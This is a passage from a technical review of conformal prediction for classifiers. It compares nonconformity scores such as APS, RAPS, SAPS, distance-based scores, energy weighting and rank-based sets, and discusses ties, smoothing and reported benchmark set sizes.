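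In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan introduced RAPS to keep such classes out. With λ = 0.1 and m = 1, a calibration case whose true class is among the network's top five scores at most 1 + 0.4. If a little over 90% of calibration cases meet this condition, the threshold for α = 0.1 is at most 1.4. A class ranked 16th or lower has a penalty of at least 1.5, so the prediction set never includes it. The coverage guarantee still holds, as it does for any score.

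The weakness of RAPS is having to choose λ and m. With λ = 0, it is APS. With a very large λ, the penalty outweighs the probabilities, so only the rank matters and easy and hard inputs get sets of almost the same size. As the previous section explained, λ and m have to be chosen using data separate from the calibration cases.

In tests of nine networks on ImageNet at α = 0.1, coverage was about 90% with both scores, but APS sets were much larger than RAPS sets. With ResNet-152, a standard image network, APS sets averaged about 10 classes and RAPS sets about 2. With Inception, which has an unusually heavy tail of small probabilities, the averages were about 89 and 5.

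SAPS goes further and discards the tail probabilities. In *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024) compared it with APS and RAPS on twelve classifiers, including standard convolutional networks, two vision transformers (ViT and DeiT) and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. For ImageNet they used 30,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing. They used a fifth of the calibration data to choose the RAPS and SAPS settings that gave the smallest sets. Coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target throughout. The table gives the average set sizes.

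| Dataset | Classes | α | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.10 | 20.95 | 3.29 | 2.98 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.05 | 44.67 | 8.57 | 7.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.10 | 7.88 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.05 | 13.74 | 6.42 | 5.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.05 | 2.54 | 2.39 | 2.25 |

The gap between APS and the other two scores, RAPS and SAPS, widens with the number of classes, as expected from the tail explanation. SAPS improves on RAPS by much less than RAPS improves on APS. Huang and colleagues did not include LAC, which in theory gives the smallest average sets, so these results don't show which of the four scores is best by that measure.

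### A benchmark of score functions

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, compared a wider range of scores. A comparison at one error level can favour one score by accident, so Boman averaged the set size over error levels from 0.001 to the model's own error rate. These averages can't be compared directly with the set sizes in the previous table, which are for single error levels.

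Besides APS, RAPS and SAPS, the benchmark covers scores that measure a distance. Label distance is the distance between the softmax output and a perfect prediction of class y, which has 1 for y and 0 elsewhere. Margin distance measures how far the output is from a tie between y and the highest-scoring other class. Mean distance compares the output with the average output for calibration cases of class y. The fast gradient score estimates how far the network's internal features would have to move to produce a perfect prediction of y. Boman computed these distances on softmax probabilities, logits or the features of the network's last hidden layer, where the definition allows. The table gives the best version of each score for ResNet-50, with u fixed at 0.001.

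| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label distance | 8.46 | 5.57 | 1.14 |
| Margin distance | 8.12 | 5.35 | 1.11 |
| Mean distance | 8.53 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 4.25 | 1.12 |
| APS | 15.5 | 6.71 | 1.19 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| SAPS | 9.60 | 4.75 | 1.26 |

No score performed best in every test. The distance scores mostly did better than APS, RAPS and SAPS, but on CIFAR-100 RAPS and SAPS did better than label and margin distance. On CIFAR-10, where there is hardly any tail, APS did better than RAPS and SAPS. On ImageNet, mean distance also performed best with the other architectures, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B16. With ViT-B16, its sets averaged 6.88 classes, compared with 25.8 for APS.

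The comparison somewhat favours the distance scores, because Boman tried several versions of each and reported the best, but used one setting of λ and m for RAPS and SAPS, and acknowledges that it may not be optimal. The mean-distance scores are also not exactly exchangeable. Boman leaves each calibration case out of its own class average, but the averages used for the new case include all the calibration cases, while those used for the calibration cases never include the new case. With 40,000 calibration images the effect is probably small, and computing the averages from the training data would remove it.

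The choice of distance matters far more than these differences between scores. With the same probabilities on ImageNet, label distance gives sets of 8.46 classes using cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and 137.7 using Euclidean distance. The formulas suggest why. When a network is nearly certain of a wrong class, the true class has a Euclidean distance of about 1.41 from the output. When a network is completely undecided among 1,000 classes, every class has a distance of about 1. At strict error levels, the threshold has to rise above 1 to cover the confident mistakes, and it then admits all 1,000 classes for every undecided input. Cosine distance has less of this problem because it divides the class's probability by the length of the probability vector, which is small for an undecided network, before subtracting the result from one.

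The benchmark does not include LAC, although label distance is closely related to it. If the distance were the sum of absolute differences, it would be exactly twice the LAC score and give the same prediction sets. The cosine and Euclidean versions order the cases differently, so their results don't show how LAC would perform.

Margin distance depends just as much on whether it is computed from probabilities or logits. In the Euclidean version, the score is the rival's value minus the class's own. On ImageNet, sets average 166.2 classes with probabilities and 8.84 with logits. When a network is nearly certain, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to 0, so their margins are all close to 1. The logits still distinguish a class with a thousandth of the top class's probability from one with a millionth.

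Boman also questions the random term u in APS. A calibrated threshold gives coverage of at least 1 − α whether u is random or fixed, and a small fixed value gives smaller sets. For ResNet-50, fixing u at 0.001 reduced the average APS set from 20.85 to 15.49 classes on ImageNet and from 18.21 to 6.71 on CIFAR-100. A small u puts the top class's score near 0, while every other class's score is at least the largest class probability, so the threshold can more easily separate the top class from the rest. The RAPS penalty already helps separate them, and fixing u hardly changed the RAPS sets. However, with u fixed, the APS score is no longer spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every input. Romano and colleagues included the random term to get that even spread.

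### Adding what softmax leaves out

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. A score computed only from the probabilities therefore cannot distinguish these two outputs. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall level of the logits shows how familiar an input is to the network, and that scores should use it.

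They give an example with two CIFAR-100 photographs, which a network classified with a confidence of 1.0 and 0.998. The first answer was right. The second was wrong, and the true class ranked only 27th. The probabilities barely distinguish the two cases, but the largest logits are much higher for the first. To measure this level they use the free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

F(x) = −τ · log( exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_K/τ) )

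Here z₁ to z_K are the logits and τ is a temperature parameter. The negative free energy −F is a smoothed version of the largest logit. It was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second.

The new score is an existing score multiplied by a weight G(x) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(−βF(x))), which is always positive and close to −F(x) when −F(x) is large. The parameter β controls how sharply the weight bends near F(x) = 0. Comparing the new score with a threshold q̂ is the same as comparing the original score with q̂/G(x), so each input effectively gets its own threshold. With τ = β = 1, an input with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a weight of 2.49, and an input with logits 12, 11 and 10 has a weight of 12.41. With u = 0.5, both inputs have APS scores of 0.33, 0.79 and 0.96 for the three classes. If q̂ is 5, the thresholds on the APS score are 2.0 for the first input and 0.40 for the second, so the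 first prediction set contains all three classes and the second only one. The weight is a fixed function of the input, so the coverage proof applies unchanged.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues added the weight to APS, RAPS and SAPS. The table gives their average set sizes on ImageNet with ResNet-50, with and without the energy term.

| α | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.60 → 1.66 | 1.77 → 1.76 | 1.67 → 1.66 |
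| 0.05 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 4.22 → 3.88 | 3.67 → 3.66 |
| 0.025 | 11.72 → 10.11 | 10.56 → 9.18 | 9.75 → 8.50 |
| 0.01 | 39.08 → 32.93 | 37.01 → 31.47 | 35.97 → 30.24 |

At α = 0.1 the energy term makes almost no difference, and APS gets slightly worse. At α = 0.01 it shrinks the sets by about a sixth. This makes sense because strict levels depend on the hardest cases, where the network may be confidently wrong. The gains were larger on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class frequencies in training. There, APS sets shrank from 45.10 classes to 34.78 at α = 0.01, and from 8.44 to 7.41 at α = 0.1.

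Another test used photographs of places on a network trained and calibrated on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't include them. No coverage guarantee applies here, and a large set better reflects the uncertainty. At α = 0.1, adding the energy term increased the average APS set from 6 to 87 of the 100 classes. RAPS and SAPS sets grew only from about 4 classes to between 5 and 6, because the rank penalty limits their size. The energy version of APS is therefore the better choice for a user who wants set size to serve as a warning.

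Adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities or the cross-entropy loss, so minimizing the loss does not directly make the energy track how familiar the input is. The energy did track familiarity in these experiments, but this is worth checking for each new network.

The ImageNet results without the energy term are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. APS sets averaged 1.60 classes at α = 0.1, smaller than those from RAPS or SAPS, whereas Huang and colleagues reported an average of 20.95 across their classifiers and *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* reported about 12 for a ResNet-50. APS sets were also the smallest on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.05, with 6.91 classes against 8.17 for RAPS and 7.47 for SAPS. The trained weights, the adjustment of the probabilities before calibration and the treatment of u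 can all change the size of APS sets, and the published figures don't show which of them is responsible. The large advantage of RAPS and SAPS over APS has therefore been found only for particular networks and settings, which is a reason to compare the scores on the model at hand before choosing one.

### How many of the probabilities are needed?

Huang and colleagues developed SAPS after an experiment in which they replaced every probability in the APS score with the same constant, leaving only the ranks and the random term. Coverage stayed at the target, and the sets got smaller on all seven ImageNet networks they tried. For Inception at α = 0.1, the average set size fell from 88.18 classes to 6.33. They concluded that the probability values might be redundant for conformal prediction.

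That conclusion is too broad. APS sums the probabilities, so hundreds of small errors in the tail accumulate in one score, and deleting the values removes the errors. LAC doesn't sum anything, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deleting values would help it. Cosine label distance uses every probability, yet in Boman's benchmark it gave smaller sets than SAPS on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though not on CIFAR-100.

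Even within the APS family, most of the improvement comes from limiting the influence of the tail probabilities, which can be done without discarding them. Huang and colleagues compared SAPS with a version of RAPS that keeps all the probabilities and starts its penalty after the first rank, as in the table of scores above. On ImageNet, the RAPS sets averaged 3.24 classes and the SAPS sets 2.98. On CIFAR-10, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.62 and 1.63.

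When the score uses only the ranks of the probabilities, the sets for easy and hard inputs differ in size by at most one class, because the score is the same for a confident first choice and a doubtful one. SAPS adds back one value per input, the largest probability, which reduces the average set size for Inception from 6.33 to about 4.6. The sets also vary more with difficulty, from about 3.5 classes when the true class ranks first to nearly 9 when it ranks below 100th.

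Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the top two, three, four or five probabilities instead of one, but this rarely helped. With ResNeXt101, another convolutional network, the average set grew steadily from 1.80 classes with one value to 2.42 with five, and ViT and DenseNet161 showed the same pattern. Inception did slightly better with two values than with one, at 4.50 classes. For scores of this kind, then, small sets depend almost entirely on a good ranking and one finely graded measure of each input's difficulty. The energy term is consistent with this, since it also adds a single number per input. It made SAPS sets smaller at strict error levels even though SAPS already included the largest probability.

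SAPS keeps only the largest probability, so the size of its sets depends on how well calibrated that probability is. Huang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-152 by varying the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before softmax. Changing the temperature changes the largest probability but not the ranking of the classes. The sets were smallest at a temperature of 1.3, where the network's confidence also best matched its accuracy, and they grew as the mismatch increased.

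## What continuity adds: ties and exact coverage

The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α works for any score, however coarse. Continuity affects how far coverage can rise above 1 − α. A user who asks for 90% coverage and gets 99% still has a valid method, but the prediction sets are probably larger than necessary.

### The upper bound

Suppose no two of the n + 1 scores are ever equal, which is true with probability one for a continuous score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage then has an exact value:

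P(Y ∈ C(X)) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The earlier argument about ranks shows that, without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the position of the threshold among their sorted scores. Any excess over the target comes from rounding k up to a whole number. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.15, k is 9 and coverage is 90% instead of the target 85%. With 500 cases and α = 0.1, k is 451 and coverage is 90.02%.

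If scores can coincide, several cases may share the k-th place, and the method includes all of them. The general upper bound therefore has an extra term:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) + ε_tie

Here ε_tie is the probability that the new case's score equals at least one calibration score. To prove the upper bound, sort all n + 1 scores and write S₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest. The set contains the true class exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎. In that case, either Sₙ₊₁ is strictly below the next score, S₍ₖ₊₁₎, or Sₙ₊₁, S₍ₖ₎ and S₍ₖ₊₁₎ are all equal. At most k of the n + 1 scores can be strictly below S₍ₖ₊₁₎, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so Sₙ₊₁ is strictly below S₍ₖ₊₁₎ with probability at most k/(n + 1). If the three scores are equal, the new score ties with a calibration score, which has probability at most ε_tie. As shown earlier, the lower bound holds even with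 ties.

This bound can be very loose because it counts ties anywhere on the scale. Suppose a program rounds scores to 1,000 equally likely values and there are 10,000 calibration cases. Almost every new score then equals some calibration score, so ε_tie is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues give, as an exercise, a bound that counts only ties at the threshold. Coverage is at most 1 − α plus the expected share of the n + 1 scores that equal S₍ₖ₎. In this example that share is about 0.1%, so with a 90% target, coverage is at most about 90.1%.

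Neither bound limits the size of the sets, which are still large if the model is poor.

### A score with three values

The rank of the true class is a valid score even if a classifier returns nothing but a ranking, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. Suppose the true class has rank 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, and the calibration set is so large that sampling error hardly matters. Only three coverage levels are possible:

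| Target coverage | Threshold | Prediction set | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 92% | 1 | top class | 92% |
| between 92% and 97% | 2 | top two classes | 97% |
| above 97% | 3 | top three classes | 100% |

A target of 90% gives 92% coverage, and a target of 95% gives 97%. More calibration data would not help. The cases with rank 2 make up 5% of the total and all have the same score, so any threshold includes either all of them or none, and coverage jumps from 92% to 97%.

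Coverage is unstable when the target is exactly 92%. The threshold is 1 if slightly more than 92% of the calibration cases have rank 1, and 2 if slightly fewer do. Each happens about half the time, even in very large samples, so coverage is 92% with some calibration sets and 97% with others. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same problem for repeated tosses of a biased coin.

### Smoothed conformal prediction

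Smoothed conformal prediction removes the excess by breaking ties at random. For each new input, it draws a random number ξ, uniform between 0 and 1, and uses it for every class. The smoothed p-value of class y is

p(y) = (G + ξ · (E + 1)) / (n + 1),

where G is the number of calibration scores greater than s(x, y) and E is the number equal to it. The added 1 counts the new case, which always ties with itself. The set contains the classes with p(y) > α. Setting ξ to 1 gives the ordinary p-value.

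In the example with three ranks and α = 0.05, the large-sample p-values are:

- Rank 1: 0.08 + 0.92ξ, which is always above 0.05.
- Rank 2: 0.03 + 0.05ξ, which is above 0.05 when ξ is greater than 0.4.
- Rank 3: 0.03ξ, which is never above 0.05.

The set therefore always contains the top class and includes the second with probability 0.6. Coverage is 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.95, exactly the target, and the average set size falls from 2 to 1.6.

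Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that smoothing gives coverage of exactly 1 − α for any exchangeable data and any n. Suppose L of the n + 1 scores are below S₍ₖ₎ and M are equal to it. The method always includes a true class that scores below S₍ₖ₎ and never includes one that scores above it. If the score equals S₍ₖ₎, the method includes the class with probability ((1 − α)(n + 1) − L)/M. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, coverage is

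L/(n + 1) + M/(n + 1) × ((1 − α)(n + 1) − L)/M = 1 − α.

Smoothing also removes the excess coverage from rounding k up, so it changes the sets even when a continuous score produces no ties between cases. In the earlier example with nine calibration cases, an error level of 0.05 was too small to give a finite threshold, so the photograph's set contained all four classes. The smoothed p-values are 0.2ξ for the dog, 0.1ξ for the wolf, and at least 0.2 for the cat and the fox. The set is {cat, fox} if ξ is at most 0.25, also contains the dog if ξ is above 0.25 and at most 0.5, and contains all four classes if ξ is above 0.5.

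*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes another way to get exact coverage, by choosing at random between two thresholds. In the example with three ranks, a threshold of 2 overshoots the 95% target by two percentage points and a threshold of 1 undershoots it by three. Using the higher threshold with probability 3/5 brings coverage to exactly 95% and gives the same sets as smoothing.

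### The cost of random sets

With smoothing, identical inputs can get different sets. If two patients had the same scan, one might get a single candidate diagnosis and the other two, purely because of the randomization. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* calls random sets arguably undesirable in most practical situations, because patients would not want a diagnosis that depends on a random seed.

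Random sets can also be misused, because the guarantee assumes one draw of ξ per input. In the 95% example, someone who reruns the method until it returns a short set will always end up with only the top class, and coverage falls to 92%.

When the target is below the model's accuracy, smoothing can make the answers worse. At a target of 90%, the top class has a p-value of 0.08 + 0.92ξ, which is at most 0.10 for about 2.2% of inputs. Those inputs, chosen at random, get an empty set, which lowers coverage from 92% to exactly 90%. For most users, 92% coverage with one class for every input is better.

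Smoothing is more useful when the excess is large, or when a researcher wants to compare set sizes at equal coverage. Lists of a fixed length rarely have exactly the target coverage, so *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* smoothed its top-k baseline by choosing at random between two neighbouring lengths. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a target of 90%, the lists averaged 3.14 classes.

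### Ties in models with continuous outputs

A numeric score can still produce many ties. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) scored each case by its weight in a support vector machine, which is usually exactly zero because few cases are support vectors. A true class with weight zero has an ordinary p-value of 1, so the prediction set contains it at every error level. If only 5% of cases are support vectors, coverage is at least 95%, even if the target is 80%.

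Softmax values are never exactly 0 or 1 in theory, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 for any probability p below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The LAC score, 1 − p, is therefore the same for a class with probability 10⁻⁸ as for one with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the network gives the true class a probability this small in more than a fraction α of the calibration cases, the threshold is 1 and every prediction set contains every class.

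Using −p as the score gives the same sets as 1 − p in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it avoids most of these ties because the 32-bit format stores small numbers much more finely than numbers near 1. Log probabilities computed directly from the logits also work for probabilities too small to store.

Ties also occur at the other end of the scale, at a score of 0. With two classes, the larger softmax value rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17, so every correct prediction with at least that gap has a LAC score of 0. These ties are harmless unless the threshold is also 0.

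Rounding for display has a larger effect. Suppose an interface reports probabilities to two decimal places and the true class has a probability below 0.005 in 6% of cases. These probabilities all round to 0.00, so at α = 0.05 the LAC threshold is 1 and every set contains all the classes, even if there are 1,000. With the unrounded values, the threshold would be slightly below 1 and could exclude most of the unlikely classes. If only rounded values are available, adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties but makes the sets random, as smoothing does.

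Without its random term (u = 0), APS always gives the top class a score of 0, so all correct top predictions tie. Boman points out that if the model's accuracy is above the target, the threshold is 0 and coverage equals the accuracy. For example, Boman's ResNet-50 classifies 96.93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a target of 90% would give about 97% coverage. If accuracy is below the target, as Podkopaev and Ramdas expect it usually will be, the threshold is above 0 and these ties don't matter.

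A random u breaks ties only if the true class has probability above 0. If the computer stores the probability as exactly 0, the random term is 0 too. The upper bound for RAPS in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* therefore assumes that every class has positive probability.

### Does APS need its random term?

The RAPS paper argues that the random term is necessary for exact coverage. Suppose that, for a particular image, a set of k classes has 91% coverage and a set of k − 1 classes has 89%. Choosing between them with equal probability gives 90%. The paper adds that this randomization is "of little practical importance", because it changes a set by at most one class. Users who switch it off get slightly conservative sets.

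Boman replies that this reasoning applies to a model with correct probabilities and a threshold fixed at 1 − α. Romano and colleagues introduced the random term for such a model. In their example, the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target is 50%. Returning the top class gives 60% coverage, so the model returns an empty set one time in six to lower coverage to 50%. With a calibrated threshold, coverage is an average over different inputs. Some inputs get k classes and others k − 1, and calibration can bring the average close to the target without random choices.

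The conservative sets come from an extra class that the RAPS algorithm includes when its random term is switched off. It scores each calibration case by the total probability of the true class and all classes ranked above it. For a new input, it returns every class whose total is within the threshold, plus the next class in the ranking. In the photograph from the earlier sections, the cat and the fox have a total probability of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.90 and no rank penalty, the algorithm also includes the dog, which raises the total to 0.95. Boman uses the same score for calibration and prediction, so there is no extra class.

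Boman is therefore right that marginal coverage doesn't require a random term. With a constant u and no ties at the threshold, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 percentage points with 10,000 calibration cases. Coverage of exactly 1 − α for every n and α requires smoothing, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Boman recommends a small positive constant such as 0.001, which breaks the ties between correct top predictions. The top class's score is then 0.001 times its probability, so more confident predictions give the top class a higher score. When the target coverage is below the model's accuracy, the threshold falls among the top classes' scores, and the inputs with the most confident predictions get empty sets. The benchmark doesn't show this because it only includes error levels up to the model's error rate.

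Podkopaev and Ramdas had already disputed the phrase "of little practical importance" in 2021, for a different reason. They argue that the random term in APS helps equalise coverage across inputs, whereas the random term in the smoothed p-value corrects marginal coverage. Making u constant removes the even spread of scores that equal coverage depends on.

In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, APS with a random u and a target of 90% has 90% coverage on both kinds of input and an average set size of 1.86. With u close to 0, APS gives the same sets as LAC. The average size falls to 1.5, but coverage is 98% on the easy inputs and 82% on the hard ones.

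Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar trade-off in a simulation with two classes, correct probabilities and a target of 95%. They compared APS with no random term, with a random term for every class, and with one for every class except the top one. All three reached the target on average. The random term could make the sets larger, but only the version that used it for every class had a threshold of about 0.95, the value that gives 95% coverage for every input. A larger calibration set did not bring the other versions to that threshold.

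The effect on set size can also be much larger than one class. The one-class limit holds for a fixed threshold, but changing u before calibration also changes the threshold. In Boman's benchmark, fixing u at 0.001 reduced the average size of APS sets on ImageNet from 49.00 to 26.18 classes for EfficientNet-B0, and from 40.87 to 25.85 for ViT-B16. The benchmark did not measure how evenly coverage was spread over easy and hard inputs, so we can't tell how much evenness was lost by making the sets smaller. The random term may also even out coverage less for real networks than it did in the simulation, because real networks' probabilities are wrong.

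A small constant u therefore suits users who mainly want small, repeatable sets, while a random u suits those who chose APS for its more even coverage. A random u can produce empty sets. To avoid them, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest keeping the random term for every class during calibration but never removing the last remaining class from a prediction set.

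## Classifiers that return only a label or a ranking

When a classifier returns only a label, the score can be 0 for the returned class and 1 for every other class. The threshold then depends only on how many of the n calibration cases the classifier got right. If it got at least k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ right, the threshold is 0 and every prediction set contains just the returned class. Otherwise the threshold is 1 and every prediction set contains all the classes.

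Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier is right 92% of the time, and the calibration set is so large that sampling error hardly matters.

| Target coverage | Version | Prediction set | Actual coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ordinary | the returned class | 92% | 1 |
| 95% | ordinary | all ten classes | 100% | 10 |
| 95% | smoothed | the returned class, or all ten with probability 0.375 | 95% | 4.375 |

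In the smoothed version, the other nine classes all have a p-value of 0.08ξ. This is above 0.05 when ξ is above 0.625, so all nine enter the prediction set together with probability 0.375, and the average set size is 1 + 9 × 0.375 = 4.375.

The guarantee holds in all three rows, but at 95% the sets are of little use. The ordinary version gives the same ten classes for every input. The smoothed version gives large sets to inputs chosen at random, so a large set doesn't mean the input is hard.

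With a small calibration set, the same thing can happen even when the classifier is accurate enough for the target. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derive the average set size of split conformal prediction for independent data. For the two-valued score and K classes, their formula reduces to

average size = 1 + (K − 1) · P(B < k),

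where B is the number of calibration cases that the classifier gets right. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 91, so the classifier may make at most nine errors. At 92% accuracy it makes ten or more in 28% of calibration sets, and each of these leads to sets of all ten classes. The average size is therefore 3.5 instead of 1. With 500 calibration cases, the chance falls to about 6% and the average size to about 1.6.

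Dhillon and colleagues also compared the two-valued score with LAC and APS on ten tabular datasets at α = 0.1. All three scores used the same kind of random forest and differed only in how they used its probabilities. The table gives average set sizes for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Two-valued score | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | 26 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.49 |
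| Landsat | 6 | 4.79 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| MagicGamma | 2 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| Adult | 2 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| CardDefault | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

On LetterRecognition and the five datasets not shown, the forest was accurate enough to meet the target, so the two-valued score gave one label per input. A user who is satisfied with 90% coverage loses nothing on these datasets by having only labels, and on LetterRecognition the sets were much smaller than those from APS. On the other four datasets, the two-valued score failed. For Landsat, a set can have only one class or all six, so an average of 4.79 means that about three quarters of the calibration sets led to all six classes. LAC reached the same target with the same forest using barely more than one class on average.

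### Frequencies for each returned label

The two-valued score treats all classes other than the returned label alike, although some mistakes are much more common than others. When a classifier returns "wolf", the animal is more likely to be a dog than a canary. Using labelled data, a user can count how often each class was the true one for each returned label. These counts form a confusion matrix. The score of class y is then one minus its estimated frequency among the cases with the same returned label.

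Suppose a classifier with three classes returns each of them equally often, and the true classes have the following frequencies.

| Returned label | A is true | B is true | C is true | Prediction set at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | {A, B} |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | {B, C} |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | {C} |

As the threshold rises, the nine entries of the table join the prediction sets in decreasing order of frequency. Each entry adds a third of its frequency to coverage, because the classifier returns each label a third of the time. The three diagonal entries give 88.3% coverage. Adding C to the set for returned label B raises coverage to 93.3%, and adding B to the set for returned label A raises it to 96.3%, which is above the target. The sets then contain 1.67 classes on average. With the two-valued score, every set would have to contain all three classes, because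 the classifier's accuracy of 88.3% is below the target.

This score is LAC with the returned label in place of the input, so the argument for LAC also applies here. If the frequencies are exact, no other rule based only on the returned label reaches 96.3% coverage with a smaller average set size.

The user should estimate the frequencies on data separate from the calibration set. Otherwise each calibration case adds to the count of its own entry in the table, which makes its score slightly too low compared with a new case's. Full conformal prediction avoids the extra split. For each candidate class, the user adds the new case to the table under that class and recomputes all the scores. This takes little computation because the classifier stays fixed and only one count in the table changes.

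Either way, the result is K fixed prediction sets, one for each label the classifier can return, so two inputs with the same returned label always get the same set. Suppose half of the inputs labelled B are easy, with true-class probabilities of 0.98 for B and 0.02 for C, and half are hard, with 0.10 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.28 for C. These average to the middle row of the table. The set {B, C} has 100% coverage on the easy inputs, where B alone would have 98%, but only 90% on the hard ones. A model with accurate probabilities could give the two kinds of input different sets.

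The table also becomes hard to fill as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes it has a million entries, and 50,000 labelled cases provide only about 50 per returned label. Most entries are therefore 0, and the classes they represent all tie at a score of 1. If more than a fraction α of the calibration cases fall in these entries, the threshold is 1 and every set contains every class. Any fixed rule for ordering the empty entries helps, such as ranking the classes by their similarity to the returned label.

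### Sets from a ranking

Some classifiers rank all the classes from most to least likely without attaching a number to any of them. Chzhen and colleagues note that a top-k list needs only this ranking, since any scores that put the classes in the same order produce the same list. But if the rank of the true class is used as the score, as in the three-rank example in the previous section, every input gets the same number of classes, and coverage jumps each time that number increases by one.

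Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets*, propose RANK, a method that can reach coverage levels between those of consecutive list lengths. It first finds the shortest list length r that reaches the target coverage on the calibration set. Every new input then gets its top r − 1 classes, plus the class in position r if that class's probability is high enough.

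In the paper's example, the true class is among the top two in 86% of calibration cases and among the top three in 92%, so r is 3 for a target of 90%. Including the third-ranked class for every input would add six percentage points of coverage, but only four are needed, so RANK includes it for the two thirds of inputs where its probability is highest. A new input has sorted probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Its third value, 0.15, is among the top 15% of third-largest probabilities in the calibration set, which is within the top two thirds, so the prediction set contains three classes.

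The proof of coverage doesn't fully apply to this procedure. Reaching 90% coverage requires including the third class in two thirds of the cases where it is the *true* class, but RANK sets its cut-off to include it in two thirds of *all* cases. If a higher probability makes the third class more likely to be right, as one would expect, coverage is at least 90%. If the probabilities were misleading, coverage could fall towards 86%. In the experiments, it was between 89.2% and 90.4% on every dataset.

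With the usual threshold, an ordinary nonconformity score can give sets of the same form as RANK, with the full guarantee. A class with rank r and probability p₍ᵣ₎ has score r − p₍ᵣ₎, so the cat, fox, dog and wolf in the earlier photograph would score 0.45, 1.70, 2.90 and 3.95. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this score orders classes by rank and uses probability only to separate classes of equal rank.

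Luo and Zhou tested RANK on eleven image and text datasets at α = 0.1, and the table gives average set sizes for seven of them. The medicine questions are multiple-choice and were answered by the language model LLaMA-13B. TweetEval is a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

| Dataset | Classes | RANK | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
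| AG News | 4 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| TweetEval | 4 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Medicine questions | 4 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 4.08 | 3.26 | 3.98 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.68 | 11.94 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

RANK had the smallest sets on nine of the eleven datasets, but some of these results mean little. On MNIST, the classifier's accuracy is higher than the target coverage, so r is 1 and RANK returns either the top class or an empty set. Its average set size was 0.90, so about a tenth of the images got an empty set. On the medicine questions, all four methods kept more than three of the four answer options on average.

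RANK's two losses were on 20 Newsgroups and CIFAR-100. Luo and Zhou attribute them to the long tail of ranks in datasets with many classes, where the true class is often far down the ranking. The sizes of RANK's sets differ by at most one class, so to cover the hard inputs it has to enlarge the sets for all inputs. SAPS, the score by Huang and colleagues that adds the largest probability to the ranking, can vary set size more and did better on both datasets.

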